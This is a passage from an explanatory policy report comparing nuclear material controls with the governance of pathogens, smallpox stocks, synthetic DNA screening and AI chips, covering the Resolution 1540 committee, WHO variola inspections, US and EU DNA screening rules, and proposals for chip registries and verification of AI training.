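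The nuclear figure is also surprisingly low, given that inspectors can weigh nuclear material. Many of the empty nuclear boxes probably belong to countries with no weapons-usable material to regulate, since few countries hold any. Almost every country has a laboratory that handles dangerous microbes, so an empty biological box is more likely to matter. The eleven-point gap may therefore understate how much better governments regulate nuclear material, where it exists, than biological material.

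### Laws on paper

The committee says that its matrices are not a tool for measuring compliance. A filled box shows that a law exists, but not whether the government has hired inspectors, whether a laboratory locks its freezers or whether the courts convict anyone. A government can quickly fill many boxes by copying a model law.

Lebanon shows how far law and practice can diverge. According to Limage, the American ambassador decided in 2014 that a US export control programme could no longer work with the country's customs agency, because the militant group Hezbollah had taken it over. The Americans trained the army instead. Under Resolution 1540, customs officers are supposed to stop non-state actors such as Hezbollah from moving dangerous goods, but a matrix would not show that Hezbollah reportedly controlled the customs agency.

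Reports to the committee can also understate a country's safeguards. Limage notes that some countries accept American help with nuclear security or with storing deadly pathogens but do not acknowledge it publicly, so their laboratories may be safer than their reports indicate. Foreign ministries usually write the reports, and they may not know about a rule on handling samples that the health ministry issued years ago. If health rules go unreported more often than nuclear ones, some of the apparent lag in biological controls is due to incomplete reporting.

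### Possible reasons for the biological lag

The difficulty of counting pathogens explains less here than it does for inspections. To fill the box on accounting, a government only needs a rule requiring laboratories to keep records of their dangerous strains. Many of the other boxes cover criminal law and exports, where counting hardly matters.

The overall percentages do not show where the missing biological measures are. Suppose accounting and physical protection make up 30% of the boxes, and biology matches nuclear technology on the rest. For the counting explanation to account for the whole eleven-point gap, the biological rate on those two duties would have to be about 37 points lower than the nuclear rate. That is possible, but if the true difference is smaller, biology also lags in laws that have nothing to do with counting.

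The chemical rate is more informative because chemicals are also widely held, yet their rate is only three points below the nuclear one and eight points above the biological one. One possible explanation, which supports input control, is that chemicals don't multiply and so are more like plutonium than anthrax. Another is that the OPCW reports every year on which members have passed the laws that the chemical convention requires, while nobody does this for the biological convention.

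The lack of a biological counterpart to the IAEA therefore looks like a real cause, though the evidence from requests for help is thin. The IAEA and the OPCW both help governments draft laws. Feakes's unit tried to do the same with voluntary funding from the European Union and others, and ran workshops in the Dominican Republic and Suriname. From 2021 the 1540 committee also passed requests for assistance to the unit, which had answered all of them by mid-2022. These requests came from only three countries, Botswana, Colombia and Sierra Leone. Either few governments wanted help with biological controls or most saw little point in asking such a small office. Feakes mentioned many other requests from Africa, which suggests that demand was higher than the requests sent through the committee showed.

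Another plausible cause is that pathogens usually fall under health or agriculture ministries, whose main job is fighting disease, while nuclear material normally has a specialised regulator. During the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 and 2015, an American programme trained police in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, and Limage credits it with creating the region's first formal links between police and medical first responders. If police and medics had no formal links before a major epidemic, they are unlikely to have written joint rules on guarding samples. Governments can fix divided responsibility, however. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to name one national authority, although chemicals also concern several ministries.

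After the Ebola epidemic, American officials tried to persuade West African governments to destroy their remaining samples of the virus. This resembled the removal of uranium from research reactors, but the host governments had more to lose. Limage describes them as torn between wanting to keep the samples for research and worrying about the danger to their own people. Even if they had destroyed the samples, the virus would still have existed in nature.

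Differences in funding do not explain the pattern well. Limage, who had run such programmes at the State Department, wrote in 2017 that work on chemical security was "vastly underfunded", and that virtually all of his former department's chemical security budget went to Iraqi forces fighting the Islamic State. By then, biology was the largest part of the Pentagon's threat reduction work. If foreign money determined how many measures governments adopt, chemistry should have trailed biology in 2022, but it was well ahead. The comparison is rough, because the funding was American and the figures cover the world. Laws also cost little to write, so a shortage of money would show up more in guards and locks, which the matrices do not measure.

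Poverty or weak administration alone cannot explain the lag either. The same countries appear in all three rows of the figures, so a government that struggles to pass any law should struggle with all three kinds. The best-supported explanation is that governments had already written many of the laws the committee later counted because nuclear and chemical treaties required them. But a parliament can pass a law on laboratory security without a treaty, and the 50% figure shows that governments have adopted many such measures.

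### The committee since 2022

Governments first gave the committee two years and then kept renewing it. WorldECR's *Resolution 1540 renewal ‘shows Security Council flexibility’* (2022) reported that on 30 November 2022 the Council extended its mandate to 30 November 2032. The vote was unanimous, although the Council had rejected Russia's complaint about Ukrainian laboratories earlier that month. Russia and the United States could still agree that terrorists should not have these weapons. That supports the idea that shared aversion survives bad relations, though renewing a committee with so little power required little of either country.

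Working together has been harder. The committee can act, even on its own experts' proposals, only if none of its fifteen members objects. Russia wants the experts under strict direction, while the United States wants them to have more freedom. In November 2025 American diplomats complained that one member's opposition had kept the experts away from regional meetings, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a briefing from an independent group that follows the Council. By March 2026 only six of the nine expert posts were filled, which meant about 32 countries' matrices for each expert, rather than the 21 or so each would have with all nine posts filled.

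The committee also had no chair. In 2025 the Council did not agree on who would lead its committees until the end of May. In 2026 it still had not agreed by 19 August, when the ten elected members and the five due to join them protested against what they called the longest delay in the Council's history. The main dispute was over the committee on Iran sanctions. *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026) cites an analyst at the International Crisis Group who said that Russia, with China's implicit support, was retaliating for the decision to reimpose those sanctions. Russia in turn accused Western members of refusing to reconsider outdated sanctions, but neither side was objecting to Resolution 1540's rules on terrorists.

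Routine work went on anyway. Britain, the usual vice-chair, submitted the year's programme, and the United States gave the annual briefing in March because it held the Council's presidency that month. The committee published its first voluntary guide to national export controls, according to UNODA's *1540er* (2026). The 157 countries that have named an official contact could still write to one another. In December 2025 the committee had agreed on how to conduct its next full review, which is due by December 2027. The experts will have to update the matrices for that review.

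## Smallpox stocks and synthetic DNA

Variola, the virus that causes smallpox, is the pathogen most like plutonium. It no longer exists in nature, and the only declared stocks are in two state laboratories, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and at Vector in Siberia. The World Health Organization (WHO) inspects both laboratories and decides which experiments they may do with the live virus. No other human pathogen is under such close international control.

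Guarding the smallpox stocks is no longer enough, because scientists have learned to rebuild viruses like smallpox from DNA that companies make to order. Some governments are now trying to control that DNA as well.

### How two laboratories came to hold the virus

The Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign against smallpox in 1958, and the United States later became one of its main backers. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. About 75 laboratories had reported holding the virus in the mid-1970s, and WHO asked them to destroy their samples or send them to a few approved centres, but it could not force them to. Keeping the virus became much less attractive after it escaped from a university laboratory in Birmingham, England, in 1978 and killed a woman who worked in the building. By 1984 only the CDC and an institute in Moscow officially had any.

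Russia moved the Moscow collection to Vector in 1994, according to the National Academies' *Assessment of Future Scientific Needs for Live Variola Virus* (1999). But technicians at Vector had told American and British visitors in January 1991 that they were already working on smallpox. If that was true, the Soviet Union had kept the virus at an undeclared site, as part of a weapons programme, while it was one of the two custodians WHO relied on. There had been an earlier warning in 1971, when smallpox escaped from a Soviet weapons facility near the Kazakh town of Aralsk and killed three people, according to *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology* (Patrick and Barton, 2024).

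### What WHO inspects

Both laboratories file inventories of their samples with WHO. In 2007 the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states, ordered an inspection of each laboratory every two years. WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* lists eight visits to CDC and seven to Vector since 2009. The inspectors are independent experts. They usually come when the laboratory has shut down and decontaminated its rooms for annual maintenance, so they can enter areas that are otherwise hard to reach. WHO publishes their reports after removing sensitive details.

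In 2019 the same team was to visit both sites, using a European standard that covers 16 aspects of managing biological risk, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019). Inspectors read documents, talk to staff and grade each problem by urgency. After the latest visit to Atlanta, in April and May 2026, they reported no problems that needed immediate correction but asked CDC for a plan to address lesser ones (WHO, 2026).

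WHO's powers exceed the IAEA's in two respects. WHO inspectors check how well the laboratories protect the virus, whereas IAEA inspectors have no mandate to check how well plutonium stores are protected. WHO must also approve any research with live variola, and it approved ten projects in 2018. By contrast, no international body decides what a nuclear-armed state may do with its plutonium.

Accounting for smallpox stocks is much weaker than accounting for nuclear material, because variola multiplies like any other pathogen, so an inventory cannot rule out theft. The system depends on keeping very few vials, giving very few people access to them, and holding those people to strict procedures. It also covers only what the two governments declare.

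### Destruction without a date

In 1996 the World Health Assembly recommended that the two laboratories destroy their stocks of the virus in June 1999. As that date approached, the Assembly allowed them to keep the stocks until 2002 at the latest, and in 2002 it dropped the deadline. In 2011 member states reaffirmed that the stocks should be destroyed but again failed to agree on a date.

The case for keeping the virus rests on research. In 2018 most of WHO's scientific advisers thought drug developers still needed live variola. American regulators had approved the first smallpox drug that July, and the advisers wanted a second one that worked differently. Most of the advisers thought new vaccine projects didn't need the live virus, and they were divided over diagnostic tests. Research on variola also helped against mpox, a related disease that spread worldwide in 2022. In May 2024 member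 states cited that benefit and said work on treatments and vaccines should continue (WHO).

The People's Health Movement, a network of health activists, still wants the stocks destroyed. Its *Smallpox eradication* argues that the laboratories are not free from risk, since inspectors keep suggesting improvements. It's also hard to see when the research would be complete, because there will always be a better drug to develop. The Assembly's resolutions are recommendations, and the two countries that would have to carry them out are the ones that want to keep the virus. As under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a few powerful states keep something that everyone else has given up.

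### The vials of 2014

In 2014 a Food and Drug Administration scientist clearing out a storeroom on the National Institutes of Health campus near Washington found 16 decades-old vials that were labeled as smallpox or looked as if they might contain it. Tests at CDC detected live virus in six of them, including a strain that scientists had not seen before. CDC then destroyed the vials in front of WHO staff and other witnesses.

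The Scientist's *Smallpox Kerfuffle Reveals Biosecurity Problems* reported that a panel set up by the National Institutes of Health found that neither agency had made any one person fully responsible for the room and its contents. For thirty years the United States had told the world that all its smallpox was in Atlanta, and had apparently believed it. No inspection of CDC could have found the error, because the vials had never been on CDC's inventory.

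Other forgotten samples may exist, particularly in countries that had many smallpox laboratories before 1977. Plutonium could also have been forgotten, but every gram came from a reactor and a reprocessing plant, and investigators can sometimes use a plant's records to estimate how much it produced. A hospital laboratory that once cultured smallpox from a patient's blisters may have left no records.

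### Eradication and input control

If the input control explanation were right, governments would control a countable pathogen almost as tightly as plutonium. They do control smallpox that tightly, even though they can count only the laboratories that have the virus, not the virus itself. Radioactive sources are easy to count, but they are spread among far too many holders for international inspection. The number of holders therefore seems to matter more for such inspection than whether anyone can measure the material.

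The eradication campaign reduced the number of holders to two. While people were still catching smallpox, hospitals needed samples for diagnosis, and locking up the samples would have achieved little when any patient could supply more. After 1977 few laboratories had any use for the virus, and a leak could have undone the work of almost every government. Laboratories therefore lost very little by giving it up. By contrast, a country that surrenders plutonium may be giving up a weapons option or an expensive fuel programme.

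Governments did the same with rinderpest, a cattle disease that international agencies declared eradicated in 2011. Laboratories in many countries had samples, and governments agreed to destroy them or move them to a few approved centres. Rinderpest does not infect people, so fear of mass murder cannot explain the agreement. Governments consolidated both the smallpox and rinderpest stocks after they had eliminated the diseases, when the remaining samples were mainly a liability. Anthrax spores survive in soil for decades, and Ebola and plague persist in wild animals, so governments can't make input control easier by eradicating these diseases first.

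The other explanations also gain some support. As the institutional explanation would suggest, WHO was the obvious agency to look after the remaining virus stocks because it had run the eradication campaign. The inspections also reveal little, because the visitors see one isolated suite of rooms during its annual shutdown. Vaynman and Volpe would expect governments to tolerate inspections under that condition. Russia admits WHO to the smallpox laboratory at Vector but has never opened its military biological institutes.

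WHO inspectors continued to visit Vector during Russia's war in Ukraine, in October 2023 and again in November 2025. By then, American access to Russian nuclear sites had long since ended and the joint initiative against nuclear terrorism had suspended its work, which suggests that the smallpox inspections did not depend only on good relations. It probably helped that a permanent international agency did the inspections and that both countries accepted the same checks. More than four and a half years passed between the 2019 and 2023 visits to Vector, but CDC had a three-year gap between inspections over the same period, so the pandemic is the most likely cause of much of the delay.

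### Horsepox and the limits of guarding stocks

In 2016 WHO's advisers learned that a Canadian team had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA it had ordered. The team published its work in January 2018. Horsepox is not a known danger to people, and the researchers were interested in it as a vaccine. But the experiment made it much harder to argue that smallpox would be gone for good once the two laboratories had destroyed their stocks.

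In 2015, experts convened by WHO concluded that synthetic biology had raised the risk of smallpox returning. The advisers who met in 2018 thought the synthesis of horsepox had made that risk more prominent. By then, WHO had updated its rules, which prohibit anyone from genetically engineering variola or trying to make live virus from DNA. The rules also prohibit any laboratory other than the two repositories from holding more than 20% of the virus's genome.

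The 20% limit is an attempt to apply a quantity threshold to genetic material, much as the physical protection convention does with kilograms of plutonium. Honest laboratories can easily follow it. But WHO can only recommend that governments write the limit into law, and WHO has no inspectors to send to the thousands of laboratories that could break it.

Scientists had published complete sequences of the smallpox virus by 1994. The People's Health Movement is therefore mistaken in arguing that synthesis would not be a risk if governments had destroyed the virus in 1996, because nobody had yet sequenced it. Some of the scientists had wanted the sequence as a permanent record, so that laboratories could destroy the virus without losing the knowledge, but that record now limits what destruction could achieve.

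Both sides in the debate over destroying the remaining smallpox stocks can use the horsepox result. Those who want to keep the virus say that the world will need better drugs if someone recreates it. Their opponents can answer that the stocks are less valuable if scientists could recreate the virus in an emergency. Either way, governments have to prepare for control to fail, and they can stockpile smallpox vaccine, whereas no comparable remedy exists for a nuclear explosion. In 2019 WHO had 2.8 million doses in Switzerland and pledges of 27 million more, out of 600 to 700 million stockpiled worldwide.

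### Screening DNA orders

Biologists routinely buy synthetic DNA from companies that build it to match a sequence the customer sends. Screening means checking these orders before they ship. Software compares each sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, an employee checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason to want the material. The company can then fill the order, refuse it or report it to the authorities.

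Screening DNA orders is meant to create a chokepoint in a field that never had one. But unlike enrichment and reprocessing plants, DNA suppliers are essential only to someone who can't get the pathogen from nature or a laboratory. Screening therefore helps most with smallpox, because guarding the stocks has closed off nearly every other source. It helps much less with anthrax, which is still available from nature and laboratories.

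Companies began screening DNA orders on their own initiative. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) recount in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* that, after scientists synthesised poliovirus in 2002, private developers wrote screening software that suppliers could choose to use. In 2006 the Guardian newspaper bought a short piece of smallpox DNA from a company that had not properly vetted the order. The larger suppliers later formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow common rules for checking orders and customers. The US government issued its first guidance in 2010, which was also voluntary.

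By 2024 most big suppliers screened their orders, but smaller ones did so inconsistently. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. That figure overstates the gap, since the 69 include some very large companies and others may screen without saying so. In interviews in 15 African countries, however, researchers described little or no screening by the companies they used, mostly because few of those countries regulate DNA synthesis.

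Suppliers that skip screening save money and deliver faster, while careful suppliers pay for a safety benefit that their competitors get for free. Even careful suppliers make mistakes. In one test, a fictitious organisation with no laboratory asked 38 suppliers for genetic material from the 1918 influenza virus. Thirty-six filled the order, including 12 of the 13 consortium members tested. Consortium membership evidently made little difference in that test, which suggests that a promise to screen gives much less assurance than an outside check on how well the screening works.

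Benchtop synthesisers create a further problem because they let customers make DNA in their own laboratories. A company that sells DNA can check each order before shipping it, but customers who own a synthesiser no longer need to order DNA. Regulators want the machines themselves to check each synthesis job, which would be fairly easy to build into new models but difficult to add to those already in use.

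### AI-redesigned proteins

Screening software has usually looked for resemblance to known threats. In 2025 researchers led by Microsoft reported that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that some screening programs no longer recognised them. The researchers designed the proteins on computers but did not make them, so they could not say how many would have worked. They warned the software's developers before publishing, and the developers issued patches that caught most of the redesigned versions.

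*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) tested four patched programs under harder conditions. Two performed robustly as they were, and upgraded versions of the other two improved. Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, who also worked on the earlier study, judged the tools effective but urged developers to find other approaches quickly. A list of suspicious sequences needs constant revision as design tools improve, but checks on customers should stay useful for longer because they do not depend on recognising the sequence.

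### The rules in late 2026

In 2024 the United States told scientists with federal grants to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened. A year later President Trump ordered officials to replace those rules within 90 days. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, fifteen months after the deadline.

According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a new U.S. policy will require anyone with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, use screening software that the government's standards institute has tested, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New machines must refuse any job that approved software has not cleared, with limited exceptions for offline work. Grant-holders who break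 the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The American policy on synthetic DNA does not cover private laboratories and companies. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. 王 (2026) quotes several American biosecurity experts on the policy in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, an article in China Science Daily. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that the standards institute would get enough money to do the work. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to take back older benchtop machines.

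A House bill and a Senate bill would extend screening to the whole American market. Scientists, technologists and former White House officials asked for such a law in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), and major American DNA companies support one.

Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, compare the American rules with those elsewhere.

| | Who would have to screen | Force | Position in late 2026 |
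|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Suppliers to federally funded life scientists | Condition of funding, with penalties | Issued in November 2026, in full effect from October 2027 |
| **United Kingdom** | No one; guidance covers suppliers and users | Voluntary | Published in October 2024 |
| **European Union** | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU | Law, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue | Proposed in December 2025, adoption expected in 2027 |
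| **China** | No one under a national screening rule | Industry commitments | BGI and Tsingke, two large suppliers, belong to the consortium |

The European proposal is the broadest of the four because it would apply regardless of who funds the research. But no national or EU-wide law in any of these places currently requires suppliers to screen every customer.

### Cooperation between companies and governments

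American DNA companies support a screening law, whereas the drug industry opposed biological inspections in the 1990s. Inspections threatened the drug companies' secrets and offered them nothing in return. A screening law would make careless competitors bear the same costs as careful ones, so the leading DNA companies have a commercial reason to want it. Mehta and Hopkins warn that it could also entrench those companies, since they can afford compliance more easily than small firms. The contrast fits the political explanation, but screening is also less intrusive than inspection. A supplier already has to read the sequence to make the DNA, and no foreign official needs to enter the customer's laboratory.

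Focusing on one input, synthetic DNA, instead of all pathogens has produced some international cooperation, though little of it is between governments. In 2024 the International Organization for Standardization published the first globally negotiated standard for screening DNA orders, which no country has to adopt. A Swiss-based body offers free screening software, developed with experts from four continents so that it would not look like an American project. Chinese and American companies follow the same consortium rules, even though their governments have no agreement on the subject.

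Mehta and Hopkins think market pressure could spread American screening rules abroad without diplomacy. American customers buy 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and foreign suppliers would have to follow the rules to sell to them. They estimate that this could reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. Their estimate assumes rules for the whole American market, but the November policy covers only part of it. A supplier may also screen only the orders that the policy covers, and suppliers with no American customers have no reason to change.

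The United States has used its position in nuclear trade similarly, by writing IAEA security guidance into its agreements with customers. But it was selling reactors and fuel that few other countries could supply. In synthetic DNA, its influence comes from being the largest buyer, and a customer that one supplier turns away can try several hundred others. Advanced AI chips are closer to the nuclear case because only a few companies can make them.

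No treaty obliges governments to require screening, and the stalled talks on the Biological Weapons Convention are unlikely to produce one soon. No government wants terrorists to obtain smallpox, so disagreement about the aim can't explain the lack of a treaty. A treaty is less necessary for screening than for disarmament, because each government can regulate its own suppliers without waiting for others. But buyers can still order from less careful suppliers abroad, and the United States cannot fix that alone. Mehta and Hopkins note that mistrust between Washington and Beijing already makes it harder to share warnings about suspicious customers across borders.

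## AI chips as a countable input

Hundreds of companies sell synthetic DNA, but one company, TSMC in Taiwan, manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips. TSMC depends on ASML, a Dutch firm that is the only maker of the machines used to print very fine circuits. Developers need tens of thousands of these chips to train the most capable AI models, and each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars. In this respect AI looks much more like nuclear weapons than like biological weapons, and many proposals for governing AI start from that resemblance.

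### The comparison with uranium

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made the first full argument that compute is the easiest input to AI development to govern. Compute is the processing power that chips supply, and the other inputs are data, algorithms and skilled people. A large training run needs a data centre that can use as much electricity as tens of thousands of American homes, so it is hard to hide. Whoever holds a chip can stop other people from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. Regulators can also count chips and measure how fast each one is.

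The AI chip supply chain is also narrower than the nuclear one. Nvidia designed more than 90% of the processors sold for AI data centres, and some stages of production have a single supplier. By comparison, each dual-use good that nuclear suppliers have agreed to control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Controls could exclude ordinary computing, since AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of the advanced chips produced in 2022.

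The comparison between chips and uranium is inexact, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix. Chips are more like centrifuges, data centres like enrichment plants, and trained models like enriched uranium. A government can prevent a bomb by removing the fissile material that would go into it. But a chip can train one model after another, and removing it afterwards does not affect the models that already exist.

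*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), one of 43 works reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), took the nuclear comparison further. One part of the strategy adapts nuclear deterrence to AI. Rival powers would threaten to sabotage one another's attempts to dominate the world with superintelligent AI. Another part would secure chips and trained models to keep dangerous AI from rogue actors. The two parts need different kinds of cooperation. Deterrence assumes that governments distrust one another, while keeping AI from terrorists is an aim they could share.

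### The number of chips in a training run

Suppose a developer wants to train a model using 10^26 arithmetic operations. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used that figure as the threshold for reporting a training run to the government. The number of chips follows from a simple division:

**chips needed = total operations ÷ (useful operations per chip per second × seconds of training)**

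Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in practice. At that rate, one chip would complete about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, so the run would need about 29,000 chips. Based on the power figures in Sastry and colleagues, the servers would draw about 37 megawatts before cooling, as much as a small town. A developer could also use half as many chips for 200 days.

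If better algorithms achieved the same result with a tenth of the operations, the run would need only 2,900 chips and less than 4 megawatts, making it cheaper and harder to detect. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a tenfold improvement takes a little over two years. The paper's range of 5 to 14 months per halving gives about one and a half to four years.

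The amount of fissile material a bomb needs does not fall in this way. The physical protection convention has kept the threshold for its strictest category at 2 kg of plutonium since 1980, whereas a compute threshold needs revision every few years as software improves.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide system that could halt dangerous training runs. One co-author works for PauseAI, which campaigns for such a halt. Under the proposal, experts would lower the compute limit whenever a new model matched an older one's performance with less compute. This would keep the limit tied to capability, but each reduction would also bring more universities and ordinary businesses under the rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a warning that limits low enough to catch small but dangerous models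 would disrupt a great deal of harmless work.

In the European Union, by contrast, some experts have recommended raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 training operations. The AI Act presumes that general-purpose models above the current threshold pose a systemic risk. Ordinary models eventually exceed any fixed threshold, while small models below it become more capable, so a single number cannot separate dangerous models from safe ones for long.

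Chip controls can still delay the spread of a capability. The leading developers use better algorithms to train stronger models, so the newest capabilities may continue to require enormous numbers of chips even as older capabilities come to require fewer. Sastry and colleagues accept that controls may affect when a capability spreads, and to whom, more than whether it spreads. They want governments to use the delay to prepare defences.

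### Chip registries and data-centre inspections

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how inspectors could account for AI chips using methods from nuclear treaties. Under its hypothetical agreement, governments would report the location and identification number of every advanced AI chip, as well as the machines that make such chips. Data-centre-grade chips would be allowed only at declared factories, data centres, storage sites or disposal sites, or in transit between them.

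Each chip would enter the registry at the factory, where it would receive a serial number. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make chips of roughly this standard. Inspectors would compare each factory's declared output with its purchases of materials, and could monitor its gates for undeclared shipments, as American inspectors did at the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk. The registry would record every later sale or move, and a chip would stay in it until inspectors had confirmed its destruction. Chips come in whole units, like nuclear fuel assemblies, so a physical count should match the registry exactly.

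Inspectors would then visit data centres, pick identification numbers at random and ask to see those chips. Suppose a site has declared 100,000 chips and secretly sent 2,900 of them elsewhere. A sample of 100 would include at least one missing chip about 95% of the time. If only 290 chips were missing, inspectors would have to check about 1,000 to be equally confident. As algorithms improve, smaller diversions would start to matter, so inspectors would have to check more chips. They would also have to check that the chips were genuine and that nobody had tampered with them.

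Hidden data centres are a harder problem. Governments could look for them with satellites, watch for purchases of cooling and power equipment, and demand inspections of suspicious sites. Heat and electricity use would reveal many large installations, though an owner might hide one underground or inside an industrial plant.

Baker estimated that inspecting chips would cost less than inspecting nuclear material or roughly the same, with "roughly the same" defined as less than ten times as much. At the time, there were between 100 and 1,000 large data centres, and the IAEA was carrying out about 2,900 inspections a year. This comparison suggests that the number of visits would be manageable, but it predates most of the recent boom in data-centre construction. At the beginning of 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing, estimated that the AI chips sold so far had a combined capacity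 of more than 15 million H100s. The 29,000 chips in the example would be about one five-hundredth of that stock.

Even a complete registry would show only where the chips were. One hall of chips might be training a prohibited model while an identical hall answered customers' questions, and the count would be the same for both.

### Checking what the chips do

Ansari assessed 20 ways of monitoring or controlling chips and rated how ready each is. A "near-term" measure needs engineering work but no new fundamental research. The main measures are listed below.

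| Measure | Purpose | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical inspection** | Confirm that declared chips are present | Usable now | Needs many staff and cannot be continuous |
| **Power monitoring** | Find large computing sites | Usable now for rough detection | Cannot by itself tell AI from other heavy computing |
| **Chip registry** | Record who holds each chip | Near-term | Relies on governments to report honestly |
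| **Location check** | Show roughly where a chip is | Near-term in software | A determined owner might forge replies |
| **On-chip meter** | Count the operations a chip performs | Needs research | No working prototype suited to enforcement |
| **Proof of training** | Confirm what a declared run did | Needs research | Methods are immature |
| **Remote shut-off** | Disable a chip that breaks the rules | Needs research | Importing countries would object |

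A location check uses the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a question that it can answer only by using its secret key, then times the reply. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 km away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem more distant but cannot make it seem closer without extracting the key. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

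An on-chip meter would count operations and report the total, or stop the chip at a limit. The H100 already has counters that record its work, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and someone who controls the chip's internal software could interfere with them. A reliable meter might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough data centres. If the compute needed for a given result kept halving every eight months for five and a half years, the shortest of these timelines, the run that takes 29,000 chips today would take fewer than 100. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, but if it does, the amount of compute used may matter much less by the time the meters are in place.

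Proof of training would work more like an audit. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training. Inspectors later repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of the training on a computer that both sides trust and check that the results match the saved copies. This could reveal a false declaration without making the model public, but the trusted computer would have to handle some of the developer's most valuable secrets.

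*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these ideas in six largely independent layers of checks. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use external devices, which either intercept the data passing between chips or measure signs of activity such as power use. The remaining three are protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. Governments could fit some of the external devices to existing chips, which would avoid much of the wait for new hardware. Whistleblower programmes need little new technology, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

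The design covers thousands of chips running for months and assumes that a government may be trying to cheat. Baker and colleagues think governments could eventually become confident in such a system, but they expect that cheats could get around its technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Existing methods can find and count chips, but most methods for showing what the chips are doing still need research. Like nuclear inspectors, chip inspectors could start with an incomplete system, as Baker recommended in 2023, but they would have less time to improve it.

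Shut-off devices would be a political problem even if engineers could build them. The United States would have great influence over a system that could disable other countries' chips, because American companies design most of those chips. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over possible tracking and shut-off features in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. The IAEA has never been able to switch off a member's reactor, and probably few governments would join if it could.

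### Where chips differ from fissile material

Chips emit no radiation, so the border monitors that can detect uranium don't work on them. A smuggler can ship them in small lots with ordinary electronics. Thousands of chips running together use a lot of power and produce heat, so a large data centre is easier to find than the shipments that supplied it.

Private companies own most of the chips, and many users rent them over the internet. International inspectors already visit private nuclear plants and chemical factories, so private ownership does not rule out inspection. A few large cloud companies hold so many chips that a regulator could cover much of the stock by dealing with them. But a cloud company's data centre contains its customers' secrets as well as its own, and those customers may include banks, hospitals, armies and rival AI developers.

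The ordinary uses of AI chips are also much broader. Power reactors can use a weaker grade of uranium than bombs need, but no similar grade separates safe AI chips from dangerous ones. The same chips can design a medicine, run a chatbot or plan a military operation. Most of their work is running existing models. Amazon's cloud business estimated that this made up 90% of its machine-learning workload, so inspectors looking for a prohibited training run would have to find it among a much larger volume of permitted activity. Software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy when operators cooperated, according to Ansari, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to disguise the work.

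Developers may not need to gather all their chips in one place. Start-ups have trained fairly small models by linking computers on different continents over ordinary internet connections. No model trained this way has matched the leading ones, but the method would weaken any monitoring system that covered only very large data centres. A customer could also split a training run among several cloud companies so that none of them saw enough to report.

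The largest difference from nuclear material comes after training. Sastry and colleagues thought that perhaps a few dozen chips could run one copy of a model that had taken thousands to train, so anyone who obtained the finished model could avoid most of the controls in this section. A thief who steals enriched uranium also avoids having to enrich it, but he has only the kilograms he stole, whereas a model can be copied again and again.

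### The "dead zone" forecast

Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to control AI to fail. They argue that military and civilian AI will look the same from the outside, with any sign of their purpose hidden in the code. Inspectors would have to see the code to tell them apart, and governments would refuse to show it because so much of their armed forces and economies will use AI.

This is a forecast from Vaynman and Volpe's theory, and their data do not test it for chips because the data exclude components such as microprocessors. They say that most of the excluded technologies would have counted as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, and that no international agreement limits them. Including these technologies would have appeared to strengthen the theory, but Vaynman and Volpe thought this support would be misleading because governments had little to gain from limiting them. The lack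 of a microprocessor treaty is thus poor evidence about whether governments could agree to limit AI chips if they badly wanted to.

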